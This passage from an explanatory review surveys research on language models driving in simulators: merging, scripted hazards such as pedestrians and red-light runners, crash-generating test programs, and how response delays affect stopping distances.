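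The differences were larger for Gemini. Its collision rate rose to 38.2% when it no longer had to choose explicitly between merging first and yielding. Making that choice may have helped it stick to one plan. Removing the instruction to drive like a human lowered the rate to 14.5% and increased the average gap from 3.8 to 4.4 metres, so the instruction may have encouraged Gemini to leave too little room.

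Removing the previous plan also reduced Gemini's collisions, but its speed graphs no longer looked like those of human drivers. Removing the plan made o3 less likely to send the faster car first, which matches how people merge. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that continuing an earlier plan had made o3 give too much weight to position and too little to speed. Removing the choice between merging and yielding changed o3's merging order in the same way, but made Gemini crash more.

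A prompt that improves one model can therefore make another worse. Developers who replace the model in a driving agent cannot assume that the old prompt will still work, even if the new model is better in general. Both models now have successors, and the study doesn't show how those would merge.

### Cars that send messages

The copies of o3 and Gemini could communicate only by moving. Two years earlier, *AgentsCoMerge* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had let cars coordinate a merge in words. Its simulated road had three main lanes and a one-lane ramp, and every car could exchange messages with the others. When a car neared the ramp entrance, its language model sent the nearby cars a message describing its next move, then used their messages to choose a driving command and plan a path.

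Hu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen-7B, that they had trained further on driving decisions and written explanations of past mistakes. They scored its driving out of 100 for comfort, speed and time to collision, with deductions for crashes and speeding. The model scored 71.5 without messages and 79.4 with them. Both scores equal the weighted sum of the three components, so neither included any deductions. The messages therefore made the merges smoother and faster, with longer times to collision, but there were no crashes for them to prevent.

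Some of the general models they compared it with drove very slowly. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a perfect safety score but averaged only about a quarter of the reference speed, which was the lower of the speed limit and the average speed of the surrounding cars.

Exchanging messages removes much of the guesswork from a merge, but only if the other cars can send and interpret them. The model also took about 10 seconds to make each decision. A car merging among human drivers still has to infer their intentions from how they move.

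### Making room on the motorway

In highway-env's merge task, described in the Farama Foundation's *Merge*, the ego vehicle is already on the main road and has to keep its speed up while making room for cars from the ramp. In the standard version, it starts at 30 m/s, 80 metres behind a car on the ramp that is travelling at 20 m/s and trying to reach 30. The run ends when the ego vehicle crashes or has covered about 340 metres, which takes 11 seconds at 30 m/s and 17 seconds at 20 m/s.

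In November 2025, Anvar and colleagues used this task and two highway tasks to test Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Gemma3-12B from Google. Each model drove 100 times in each setting, using the same prompt with four numbers and five driving commands.

They compared the models with an agent that had learned by trial and error over 50,000 practice steps, all on "highway-fast", a version of the highway that needs less computing power. The name refers to the speed of the simulation, not the traffic.

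The table gives each driver's success rate and average speed. Anvar and colleagues report speed as a score from 0 (20 m/s) to 1 (30 m/s), so Gemma's score of 0.05 on highway-fast means 20.5 m/s.

| Driver | Highway | Highway-fast | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 89%, 26.8 m/s | 79%, 26.4 m/s | 73%, 27.4 m/s |
| Qwen3-14B | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s |
| Gemma3-12B | 91%, 20.7 m/s | 94%, 20.5 m/s | 75%, 21.4 m/s |

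Gemma's success rate on the merge was two percentage points higher than the trained agent's, too small a difference to matter with 100 drives each. The trained agent is also a weak baseline here because it had never practised merging. Qwen did much worse than either, crashing in 69 of 100 drives, even though a complete run lasts at most about 17 seconds.

Anvar and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the merge partly to missing information. The scene description didn't include turn signals or the positions of other cars. It also didn't mention a ramp, so the models couldn't know that a lane was about to end and that its driver would need room. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the models don't understand merging.

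Driving slowly helped Gemma less in the merge than on the highway, where faster traffic soon left it behind. One reason may be that the merge run is short, so the other cars have less time to pull away. Another car also joins from the ramp later in the run.

The starting speed may also have hurt Qwen's results. A model that often answers "keep going" will drive gently if it starts slowly, but here it starts at 30 m/s and so approaches the joining car quickly.

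### Why did both models slow down?

Anvar and colleagues give an example in which Qwen and Gemma both seem to have contradicted the prompt. The ego vehicle was travelling at 22 m/s. The time to collision was 1 second in the left lane, 1 second in its own lane and 4 seconds in the right lane. According to the prompt, if the time to collision is below 2 seconds in the current lane and above 3 in a neighbouring lane, the model should prefer to change to the safest lane. That was the right lane, but both models chose to slow down.

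Whether slowing down would have prevented a crash depends on the speed of the car ahead, which the models did not have. A time to collision of 1 second could mean that the car ahead was 2 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s, or 7 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* sets the default target speeds at 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so "slower" could not take the ego vehicle below 20 m/s.

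If the car ahead was travelling at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle could just avoid a collision by slowing down to match it. If the car ahead was travelling at 15 m/s, the gap would keep closing at 5 m/s or more, and the ego vehicle would hit it within 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The models could not have known this, because the prompt did not mention the minimum speed.

Changing lanes might not have worked either, because the ego vehicle would have had only about a second to leave its lane. The times may also be rounded, since the simulator's standard version predicts collisions in one-second steps, according to the Farama Foundation's *Observations*. But the prompt's rule was clear, and the four numbers gave no reason to slow down rather than move right.

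Anvar and colleagues interpret the choice as part of a general bias towards caution. Another of their examples supports this: at 25 m/s, with 6 seconds to collision in its own lane, the ego vehicle was below its target speed and the prompt allowed it to speed up, but both models kept its speed the same. However, at 28 m/s with 8 seconds to collision, Gemma sped up.

The models changed lanes so rarely that it suggests they were also failing to follow the instructions. Gemma never changed lanes in 300 drives. Qwen's averages imply about ten lane changes in 300 drives, while the trained agent made one to five per drive, depending on the task. A driver that was only being cautious would still change lanes when staying put was more dangerous.

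The prompt's wording may be partly to blame. Its rules refer to lane changes, but its list of actions calls them "Turn Left" and "Turn Right". On a motorway, turning right could mean driving off the road, which a sensible driver would avoid. The prompt also allows slowing down "when unsure". The models had to answer with a single digit, so they gave no reasons that might show how they interpreted these instructions.

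The simulator's minimum speed of 20 m/s helps explain why choosing to slow down lowered Gemma's success rate so little. The simulated car kept moving at that speed, whereas a driver who kept choosing "slower" on a real motorway would eventually stop in a live lane. The minimum speed doesn't explain why the models chose to slow down, because they had no information about it and could not learn from one drive to the next that slow driving scored well.

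The choice at 22 m/s is therefore best described as a failure to apply a written rule, possibly caused by the confusing menu. An easy test would be to rename the two commands "change to the left lane" and "change to the right lane" and repeat the drives. If the models then moved right, the original result would be mostly due to the prompt. If they still slowed down, the case for a bias towards caution would be stronger.

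### Scoring another driver

Anvar and colleagues also tested hybrid agents, in which a language model helped train a conventional driving program. The program learned from a reward that increased with speed and fell after a crash, and from scores of 0 to 10 that Qwen or Gemma gave each action during training. The scores were based on the ego vehicle's speed and the time to collision in its own lane before and after the action. The program then drove the test without a language model.

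The researchers combined the simulator's reward with the language model's score, divided by 10, in three ways. Both values lie between 0 and 1. The first method adds them, and the second averages them. The third subtracts 0.5 from the divided score before adding it to the reward, so that a low score counts as a penalty, and then rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

| Merge results after 50,000 practice steps | Added | Averaged | Centred |
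|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from Qwen3-14B | 90%, 23.0 m/s | 54%, 27.9 m/s | 74%, 27.3 m/s |
| Scores from Gemma3-12B | 91%, 23.9 m/s | 98%, 23.4 m/s | 97%, 23.7 m/s |

The three formulas are almost the same, although Anvar and colleagues treat them as different ways of using the scores and describe centring as a middle ground. The centred total, R + s − 0.5, runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Rescaling it to between 0 and 1 means adding 0.5 and dividing by 2, which gives (R + s) ÷ 2, the average. The first method gives twice that amount at every step. Doubling every reward can change how learning proceeds, but it does not change which way of driving receives the most reward.

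If the software rescaled the total in this way, the reward formula can't have caused the 20-point difference between Qwen's averaged and centred agents. The difference probably reflects chance in the training or in Qwen's scores. The table would then in effect contain two attempts at the same experiment for each model. Gemma's two results are 98% and 97%, while Qwen's are 54% and 74%, so Gemma's scores seem to have been the more dependable guide.

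The program trained with Gemma's scores merged successfully in 91% to 98% of drives, compared with 73% for the program trained without them and 75% for Gemma driving by itself. It drove more slowly than the program trained without the scores but faster than Gemma. Gemma was more useful for judging another driver's actions than for choosing its own, perhaps because it scored each action afterward, when the new speed and time to collision were already known.

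## What do they do when another road user stops, swerves or breaks the rules?

Merging drivers can usually see a conflict coming and have a few seconds to resolve it. Drivers get less warning when the car in front brakes hard, a pedestrian steps off the kerb or another driver runs a red light. Researchers originally tried language models because of rare events like these, but the events seldom occur by chance in a short simulation, so researchers have to create them.

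### Putting surprises into a simulation

The simplest way to test this is with a scripted event, a hazard that the tester writes into the simulation, such as the car ahead braking hard, a car cutting in from the next lane, a pedestrian stepping out or a driver ignoring a red light. Because the tester knows exactly when the hazard began, they can measure how soon each model responded.

The result of a test can depend on what triggers the event. Suppose a pedestrian 100 metres down the road steps out 8 seconds into the drive. A car travelling at 10 m/s will be 20 metres away by then, but a car travelling at 5 m/s will be 60 metres away and will hardly need to react. The slow car passes the test without showing that it can deal with a pedestrian. If the pedestrian instead steps out when the car is two seconds away, both cars have the same time to react.

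Testers can also make the other drivers more aggressive in general, as Jin and colleagues did in SurrealDriver. This can produce combinations of events that nobody thought to script, but two models may then meet different hazards, so a fair comparison takes many drives.

A more elaborate method uses a program to work out which manoeuvre by another vehicle will cause a crash.

### Programs that look for a crash

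AnchorDrive, the system in which Jiang and colleagues had a language model drive two cars at once, stages a collision from a written request. The published examples include a car that brakes suddenly so that the ego vehicle runs into it, a car that overtakes and cuts back too early, and a car that changes lanes into the ego vehicle's side. In a fourth, a car tries to cut in front of another, has to swerve back and hits the ego vehicle.

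Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plans both cars' movements 0.4 seconds at a time. Its accelerations can be unnaturally jerky, so a separate program trained on recorded motorway traffic redraws the paths, keeping key moments such as the start of a cut-in. The drawback is that the two cars collide slightly less often after this step, in 86% of scenes instead of 91%.

Gemini was steering the ego vehicle into the crash on purpose, so the 86% does not measure how badly it drives. To turn such a scene into a test, a researcher has to let the system being tested control the ego vehicle, and that system may brake in time.

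*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a written request. The language model DeepSeek-V3 finds similar scenes in a library and uses them as examples to write a structured description of the new one. Software then converts the description into code for a modified version of highway-env. The hazards include sudden braking, speeding, tailgating at half a metre and cutting in from 1.2 metres to the side.

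A conventional program then learns by trial and error to drive the attacking car aggressively. The researchers then keep that program unchanged while they train a second one to drive the ego vehicle and avoid the attacks. The table shows the results for four kinds of ego manoeuvre.

| Ego vehicle's manoeuvre | Collisions before avoidance training | Collisions after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
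|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% | 3 | 7 |
| Changing lanes | 57.1% | 24.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% | 4 | 8 |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% | 2 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the number of timeouts as stable, but it rose in every category. In some of the avoided collisions, the car may therefore have hesitated until the time ran out.

Even after training, the ego vehicle crashed in about 40% of the scenes. This rate doesn't predict how often it would crash on real roads, where other drivers rarely try to cause a crash. Some of the attacks may have been impossible to escape. A researcher could check this by giving another program the attacker's path in advance and seeing whether any response avoids the collision.

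AnchorDrive and PCASim both generate hazards for testing other systems. Neither study had a language model try to avoid a crash, so their collision rates don't show how well language models handle surprises.

### When does the text justify braking?

A test of a driver's reactions has to identify when braking becomes justified. For a language model that reads a description of the scene, that moment depends on both what happens in the street and what the description includes.

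Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and receives an update every half-second. Its path extends one metre to either side of its centre line. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb:

> 0.0 s: Pedestrian 30 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right, standing still, facing along the road.
>
> 0.5 s: Pedestrian 25 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right, standing still, facing your path.
>
> 1.0 s: Pedestrian 20 m ahead, 2.5 m to the right, moving left at 1.5 m/s.
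>
> 1.5 s: Pedestrian 15 m ahead, 1.75 m to the right, moving left at 1.5 m/s.
>
> 2.0 s: Pedestrian 10 m ahead, 1 m to the right, moving left at 1.5 m/s.

In the update at 0.5 seconds, the pedestrian has turned towards the road, which is a reason to ease off. An emergency stop isn't justified yet, because people at a kerb often face the road while they wait for a gap.

The update at 1.0 seconds is the first with enough information to justify braking. The pedestrian will reach the edge of the ego vehicle's path in 1.0 second and leave the far side in 2.3 seconds. The ego vehicle will arrive in 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0 seconds, while the pedestrian is still in its path.

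If the description listed positions without speeds, the model could detect the sideways movement only at 1.5 seconds, when it had two positions to compare. The table shows the effect of that half-second delay, assuming that the pedestrian keeps walking and the car responds immediately.

| Braking starts | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle slowing (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Stops 11.7 m short | Arrives 0.4 s after the pedestrian has left the path |
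| 1.5 s | Stops 6.7 m short | Arrives just as the pedestrian leaves the path |
| 2.0 s | Stops 1.7 m short | Hits the pedestrian at 7.7 m/s |

Gentle slowing at 1.0 seconds avoids a collision only if the pedestrian keeps walking. If the pedestrian notices the car and freezes in its path, the car hits them at 4.5 m/s. Hard braking avoids a collision in both cases.

A tester can check whether a model is responding to the step off the kerb by running a second version in which the pedestrian stays put. The two descriptions are identical up to the 0.5-second mark. A model that brakes hard in both versions has avoided the collision, but it hasn't distinguished a crossing pedestrian from a waiting one.

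### Hidden cars and a red-light runner

*CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in six accident-prone scenes. Its test environment, TalkingVehiclesGym, runs in CARLA. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini as the driver. Every half-second of simulated time, the model read a scene description, reasoned step by step and chose a command such as "go", "stop" or "slow down".

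In three scenes, other vehicles block the ego vehicle's view of the danger. The software that writes the descriptions leaves out anything the ego vehicle could not detect, but one of the parked or waiting vehicles has a better view and can send messages in plain English. In the other three scenes, two cars want the same space and can negotiate.

The table gives the collision rate over 90 drives in each setting. "Untrained" means that the agent had no practice in the scene.

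| Scene | Untrained, no messages | Untrained, messages | After practice, messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a broken-down truck that can send messages | 93.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| Crossing on green as a hidden car runs a red light | 93.3% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Turning left when trucks hide the oncoming lane | 93.3% | 85.6% | 6.7% |
| Overtaking when the oncoming car can send messages | 89.9% | 87.8% | 3.3% |
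| Joining a busy motorway | 100.0% | 67.2% | 6.7% |
| Crossing a stream of traffic to leave a motorway | 33.3% | 53.3% | 18.3% |

The untrained agents did badly even when they could exchange messages. Sometimes their messages left out information the other driver needed. Other messages made sense to a human reader, but the agent that received them still chose the wrong command. In the motorway exit scene, the agents did worse with messages than without them. Cui and colleagues also briefly tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 and saw a similar pattern, but they did not test a reasoning model.

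The last column shows the effect of CoopReflect, the paper's method of learning by trial and error. The agents practised each scene up to 60 times, split equally between safe and dangerous versions. After a failure involving poor cooperation, GPT-4o played each agent in a debriefing. One agent proposed a joint plan, the others revised it, and each wrote notes for itself. The software added these notes to the agent's prompt for the next drive. As in DiLu, the model itself did not change.

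In the red-light scene, the agents settled on a plan in which the stopped truck watched the junction and the car with the green light waited until the truck reported the junction clear. In one example, the truck warned that a car was 10.6 metres to its left and approaching at 8.6 m/s. At that speed, the car would draw level with the truck in 1.2 seconds, but the warning was two seconds old when the other agent used it. Such warnings soon go out of date, so the plan called for repeated updates. In some scenes, long messages confused the agents, and they ended up using short signals such as "hold" and "go".

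Practice without messages hardly helped in the red-light scene. Two other learning methods left the collision rate at 93% and 94%, because nothing in the description revealed the car that was about to run the light. These crashes are weak evidence of poor judgement, although a cautious driver might have edged forward instead of trusting the green light. At the motorway merge, where the danger was visible, practice without messages cut collisions from 100% to 15%.

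The agents improved a lot after practice, but they were tested in the same six scenes they had practised in. They could also clear their notes and start again up to three times if the practice went badly. The results therefore show that a model can learn to handle a particular hazard after crashing into it repeatedly, but not whether it can handle one it has never met. The plans also depend on a well-placed vehicle that has a transmitter and sends an honest, accurate message. If the truck at the junction had no transmitter, the agents would not know about the hidden car.

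In the first overtaking scene, the untrained agent without messages completed every drive in the safe version, where the road was clear, and none when a car was coming. It seems to have pulled out in both cases, so its perfect score on the clear road doesn't show that it could judge whether the road was clear.

Cui and colleagues also trained DistilGPT2, a much smaller language model, to imitate the successful drives. It never crashed in either version of this scene, but it completed only 14% of the drives on the safe road, compared with 83% on the dangerous one. It ran out of time in the rest. This may be because it had learned to set off after the oncoming car passed, a cue that would be missing on a clear road.

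### A language model that can only slow the car

*DualAD* (Wang, Kaufeld and Betz, 2024) let an ordinary planning program drive and used a language model to watch for danger. The model read a text summary of the surrounding road users and suggested a speed limit between 0 and 15 m/s. The software applied the limit only if it was lower than the planner's speed, so the model could slow the car but could not steer it or make it go faster.

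The researchers tested three planners in nuPlan, with and without the language model. The main comparison used 55 recorded scenes in which the simplest planner, a standard car-following formula, had scored worst. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine several aspects of driving, so they are not success rates.

| Planner | Responsive traffic, planner alone | Responsive traffic, with model | Replayed traffic, planner alone | Replayed traffic, with model |
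|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following formula | 34.6 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| Formula with path search | 39.8 | 57.3 | 52.4 | 60.3 |
| Frenetix, a more advanced planner | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 75.6 |

The tests used GLM-4-Flash, a small language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, except for Frenetix's test with responsive traffic, which used GPT-4o. Adding a language model helped the middle planner most and barely helped Frenetix, which already predicts other vehicles' movements. The language model may therefore have been correcting weaknesses in simple planners rather than adding an understanding of danger that good planners lack.

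The choice of scenes also favours the model. If researchers select scenes because a planner drives badly in them, many changes to that planner will look like improvements. The comparison does not show how often the model would slow the car for no reason on an ordinary drive.

In a small comparison on ten difficult scenes with responsive traffic, the middle planner scored 13.5 by itself, 22.1 with GLM-4-Flash and 44.9 with GPT-4o, a stronger model. With GLM-4-Flash, 20% of the simulations failed because the model's output was in the wrong format. A car needs a safe fallback for such failures, since one can happen just when the car needs to brake.

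The wording of DualAD's summaries can hide a danger. In the pedestrian case, the text would change at 1.0 seconds from "facing" to "moving towards the ego vehicle's planned trajectory", which is a clear warning. But the published rules use "towards" only for road users at least one metre to the side of the path. Anyone crossing closer than that gets the default label, "away from". If the software follows these rules, it would describe a pedestrian directly in front of the car as moving away from its path.

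The model also received a description of only one moment at a time, so it could not detect that a car ahead had begun to brake unless the car's lower speed already looked dangerous. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the fact that the text left out lanes and pavements. DriVLMe, another system from 2024, drove from video and talked with its passenger. Its developers reported that it had difficulty with unexpected events and sudden changes to its task.

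### Braking in a stream of traffic

Small decisions by drivers can make another road user stop suddenly, even when no stop is scripted. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) put 22 cars driven by GLM-4-Flash on a simulated ring road 230 metres long. The setup copied a 2008 experiment in which 22 people tried to drive steadily around a ring at about 30 km/h. Waves of stopping and starting appeared even though nothing was blocking the road.

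Each copy of the model received its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the last five seconds of these values. Every half-second it chose a change in speed. A safety layer could override the choice and brake if the gap became too small.

The cars began at 8.3 m/s with gaps of about 6 metres, or 0.7 seconds of driving at that speed. Cars controlled by a car-following formula kept an almost constant 7.8 m/s. The language-model cars soon formed stop-and-go waves, and their average speed fell to 5.4 m/s.

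In one example, three cars were travelling at the same speed with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two of the models slowed their cars slightly, while the third, whose car had the smallest gap, sped up by 0.5 m/s. In one run, at least one pair of cars in similar positions made opposite choices in 18% of the half-second steps. With 22 cars there are 231 possible pairs at every step, so this figure alone does not mean that contradictions were common. But small differences were enough to shorten gaps that were already short.

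The first hard braking in that run came after 5.4 seconds. One car's gap had shrunk from 5.8 to 4.4 metres, and the safety layer braked at 2.3 m/s² while the model's chosen speed was still 8.3 m/s. The car behind then had to react, and the disturbance travelled backwards around the ring. Qi and Guan report that 92% of hard-braking events involved both the model and the safety layer, but they did not establish which usually acted first.

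The researchers then mixed language-model cars with cars that followed the formula. With four language-model cars among the 22, traffic broke down in three of ten runs. With five, it broke down in six of eleven, and with six it broke down every time. The number of times a gap fell below 2.5 metres rose about 2.6-fold when the number of language-model cars went from five to six. When only ten cars shared the ring, with gaps of about 18 metres, traffic kept flowing even when language models drove all ten.

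People also produced waves in the original experiment, so the waves do not prove that GLM-4-Flash drives worse than people. But the model's waves formed in under a minute, compared with about three minutes for the human drivers. Qi and Guan used one small model, prompts in Chinese and very short gaps, and did not test whether a stronger model would drive more steadily.

Their search for papers from January 2024 to July 2026 found 11 candidates, and only one had language models directly controlling several vehicles in a closed-loop traffic simulation. This count is too low, since AgentsCoMerge and the study by Cui and colleagues both seem to meet the same criteria but are not on the list. Even so, the field is small, and most of its studies do not include a sudden hazard.

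### Braking for everything, or braking too late

An agent that brakes for every anomaly will rarely hit anything in front of it, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. Suppose a car is 8 metres behind the ego vehicle, both travelling at 10 m/s, when a pedestrian appears. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in 8.3 metres. The driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard, so the following car needs 10 + 8.3 = 18.3 metres to stop. It has only 8 + 8.3 = 16.3 metres, so it hits the ego vehicle at about 4.9 m/s.

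If the pedestrian has stepped out, being hit from behind is an acceptable result of braking hard, because the agent avoids hitting a person at 10 m/s. If the pedestrian stays at the kerb, the agent has caused a crash unnecessarily. The better response at 0.5 seconds is to slow down gently. The driver behind can do the same, and the ego vehicle will need less distance to stop if the pedestrian does step out.

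If a model's only command for slowing down is "slower", it cannot choose between easing off and an emergency stop. It also cannot account for a car behind it if the scene description leaves that car out. DualAD's summaries list vehicles behind, but the model could only lower the speed, so it could not change lanes to escape.

The simulator can also hide the risk of braking too much. In nuPlan's responsive mode, the cars behind handle a sudden stop better than many human drivers would, and in a replay they do not react at all. A fair test needs following cars that sometimes drive too close and take a realistic time to respond, and it needs to record collisions from behind separately.

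Models have been both too bold and too cautious. GPT-4o mini usually drove into the hidden or oncoming cars in TalkingVehiclesGym, while DistilGPT2 waited on an empty road. In Jia and Li's braking test, GPT-4o mini was either reckless or timid, depending on the examples in its memory. GPT-4o was also too cautious in the UK hazard test, where it raised false alarms on most of the harmless images, although that test involved no driving. The prompt, the examples and the available commands can make the same model too bold or too timid, so neither description fits language models in general.

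A useful comparison would vary how readily an agent brakes and plot how often it hits the hazard, stops hard when there is no hazard, and is hit from behind. Two agents that hit the hazard equally often could differ greatly on the other two measures. The comparison should also measure reaction time from the moment the description first justifies braking, because the car keeps moving while the model produces its answer.

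### Pedestrians who change direction

None of these experiments tests how a language model responds when a pedestrian swerves. TalkingVehiclesGym's six scenes contain only vehicles. AnchorDrive's recordings come from motorways, and every road user on the ring road is a car. PCASim uses junction recordings that include pedestrians, but its attackers are vehicles.

DualAD comes closest to testing how a system handles pedestrians, because its summaries can include them. However, nuPlan's pedestrians cannot react to the ego vehicle. The scores also combine all kinds of scenes, so we can't tell how the system did with pedestrians.

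The gap matters because a pedestrian can change direction much faster than a car. In the example, someone who has almost crossed the path might turn back for a dropped phone. A forecast based on their last speed would place them safely on the far side, and a model that had just chosen "faster" would have to reverse that decision within one or two updates. Cyclists who swerve around a pothole or an opening car door pose a similar problem, and the scene description may not include the pothole or door.

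CARLA already has pedestrians, so a tester could script such cases without building a new simulator. The same pedestrian could wait, cross steadily, freeze halfway or turn back, with the scene description identical in every version until the behaviour changes. Varying the timing of that change would show whether the agent keeps checking the pedestrian after its first decision or just carries out its original plan.

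## What changes when traffic does not wait for the model's answer?

Most of the tests so far set no time limit on the model's decisions. On a real road, the car keeps moving while the model works on its answer. The response delay is the time from when the software describes a scene to when the model's action takes effect.

### A simulator that stands still

highway-env advances only when the test program tells it to, so no car moves while the model works on its answer. Other simulators can pause in the same way, which is how GPT-4 could spend an average of 19 seconds on each decision at the LimSim++ intersection without any effect on the driving. The merging study queried its models once per simulated second, but that doesn't tell us how many real seconds they needed.

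Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that only a small code change is needed to stop the environment from waiting for the model. In the usual test loop, the program calls the model and waits for it to finish. In their version, the model has a fixed time to answer. If it misses the deadline, the program applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction, and the environment advances.

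Pausing traffic while the model answers is reasonable if researchers only want to know whether the model chooses well, and it prevents crashes caused by a busy server. But it hides how far the car would travel before a command takes effect, and that the command was meant for an earlier scene.

### Stopping from 50 km/h

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops in 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres. Every second of delay before braking adds 13.9 metres. The last column of the table assumes that a pedestrian is standing in the car's path, 30 metres ahead.

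| Response delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 15 m | Stops 15 m short |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 28 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 2 s | 27.8 m | 42 m | Hits the pedestrian at 46 km/h |
| 3 s | 41.7 m | 55 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

With a delay of 3 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake.

The delay can be longer than the model's answering time. If the pedestrian steps out just after the software has described the scene, the answer in progress cannot take the pedestrian into account. The model has to finish that answer, receive a new description and answer again. A model that needs 3 seconds per answer may therefore take almost 6 seconds to respond, and the car would need 97 metres to stop.

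### How long the models took

*HighwayLLM* (Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah, 2024) provides an early measurement of how long a language model takes to answer. It paired the model with a conventional program that had learned by trial and error when to change lanes, and tested them in traffic recorded on German motorways. In one version, the program chose the manoeuvre and the language model wrote out the car's next three positions, which took an average of 6.79 seconds. In the other, both chose a manoeuvre independently, and the car changed lanes only if they agreed. The language model took 2.89 seconds to give this simpler answer, and the learned program took 0.002 seconds.

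The average number of collisions fell from 3.84 with the program alone to 0.28 with the language model as a safety check. But the car averaged 111 km/h with the check, so it would have covered 89 metres during each one. Yildirim and colleagues called the simulation real-time but didn't explain how it handled this delay, so the lower collision count doesn't show that the check would finish in time on a real road.

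Newer models are not always faster. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran DiLu's method with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The model took an average of 12.4 to 14.3 seconds per decision, depending on the traffic, although each decision covered only one second of driving. On the easiest of the three roads, the average drive lasted 23 simulated seconds and would have taken about five and a half minutes to compute.

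In *Steins;Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) timed five models on a three-lane motorway in highway-env. Each model drove ten runs of 20 simulated seconds, choosing one command per second. The last column is each model's answering time multiplied by its average speed.

| Model | Time per decision | Average speed | Distance covered during one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 20.31 s | 81 km/h | 457 m |
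| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 s | 72 km/h | 41 m |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.86 s | 68 km/h | 35 m |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.97 s | 75 km/h | 20 m |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 s | 10 km/h | 1 m |

None of the five had a collision. DeepSeek's perfect record was possible only because the simulator paused while the model answered. In continuous traffic, the 20-second drive would have ended before DeepSeek gave its first answer. Qiu and Schotten call this delay prohibitive.

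Much of the difference comes from the length of the models' output. DeepSeek produced about 1,370 tokens per decision, compared with about 30 for GPT-5.4 mini and 10 for Llama.

### Letting the clock run

Researchers can make a step-by-step simulator account for the model's delay. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes one method, in which the program measures how long the model took to answer, converts that time into simulation steps, and keeps applying the previous steering, throttle and braking for that many steps. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds and the answer takes one second, the car repeats its old command for about 20 steps.

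*SWIFT* (2026) tested a camera-based driving system with fixed delays on 220 routes in CARLA. With a half-second delay, the system's driving score fell sharply to 50.24 out of 100. With a one-second delay, the score was 11.32, and the system completed fewer than 1% of the routes successfully. The researchers concluded that closed-loop driving requires a delay as short as about 0.1 seconds. Longer delays also meant fewer decisions, because the system started each decision only after the previous one had taken effect.

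An agent that chooses from a menu of driving commands would probably handle the same delay better. In the *SWIFT* test, the car held its steering angle while it waited, so it could leave the road on a bend. In highway-env, a low-level controller keeps the car in its lane while it waits for a command. But the controller does not brake for pedestrians, so the stopping distances above still apply.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the effects of old commands and old images separately. With a half-second deadline, SimLingo, the agent that obeyed stop signs in an earlier study, collided on 80% to 90% of routes because the car kept repeating old commands. ORION needed about one second per answer, so it missed every deadline and never left the starting point.

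The researchers then froze the camera image at random for up to 1 or 3 seconds but let the system keep making new plans from the car's current speed and position. Collisions stayed close to normal. An old image therefore did less harm than an old command, though new hazards may rarely have appeared during the random freezes.

A test can also understate the delay if its simulation runs slower than real time. In *Patronus* (2026), a model with about 10 billion parameters took a median of 10.9 seconds to answer, but the simulation ran at roughly half of real speed, so only about 5 seconds passed for the simulated traffic. A faster computer could have changed both figures, so studies need to report the delay in both simulated and real time.

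### Longer reasoning or a fresher picture

Step-by-step reasoning often improves a model's answer, but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during two extra seconds of reasoning. Whether the better answer is worth the delay depends on how quickly the scene is changing.

Wen, Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off between quick answers and long reasoning in three simple games, including one about crossing several lanes of traffic. They used DeepSeek's V3, which answers quickly, and R1, which reasons at length. They counted time in tokens so that the results would not depend on the computer's speed, and the game advanced after every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

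The agent that used R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 out of 1 with the most time and 0.05 with the least. In one game of Snake, it planned from an outdated position and steered into a wall. The agent that used V3 to answer at every step kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the tasks got harder. Cutting R1 off at the deadline often stopped its reasoning before it reached a usable move, so this approach did not combine the strengths of both agents.

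Even the tightest limit was generous by the standards of driving. At 100 tokens per second, 4,000 tokens take 40 seconds.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic comparison in *RT-Safe* with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models used images and some text to guide a walking agent through simulated streets. They covered the same 36 routes twice, once with the simulation paused during each decision and once with it running.

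| | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per journey | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions during a decision | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions during a movement | 3.3 | 6.4 |

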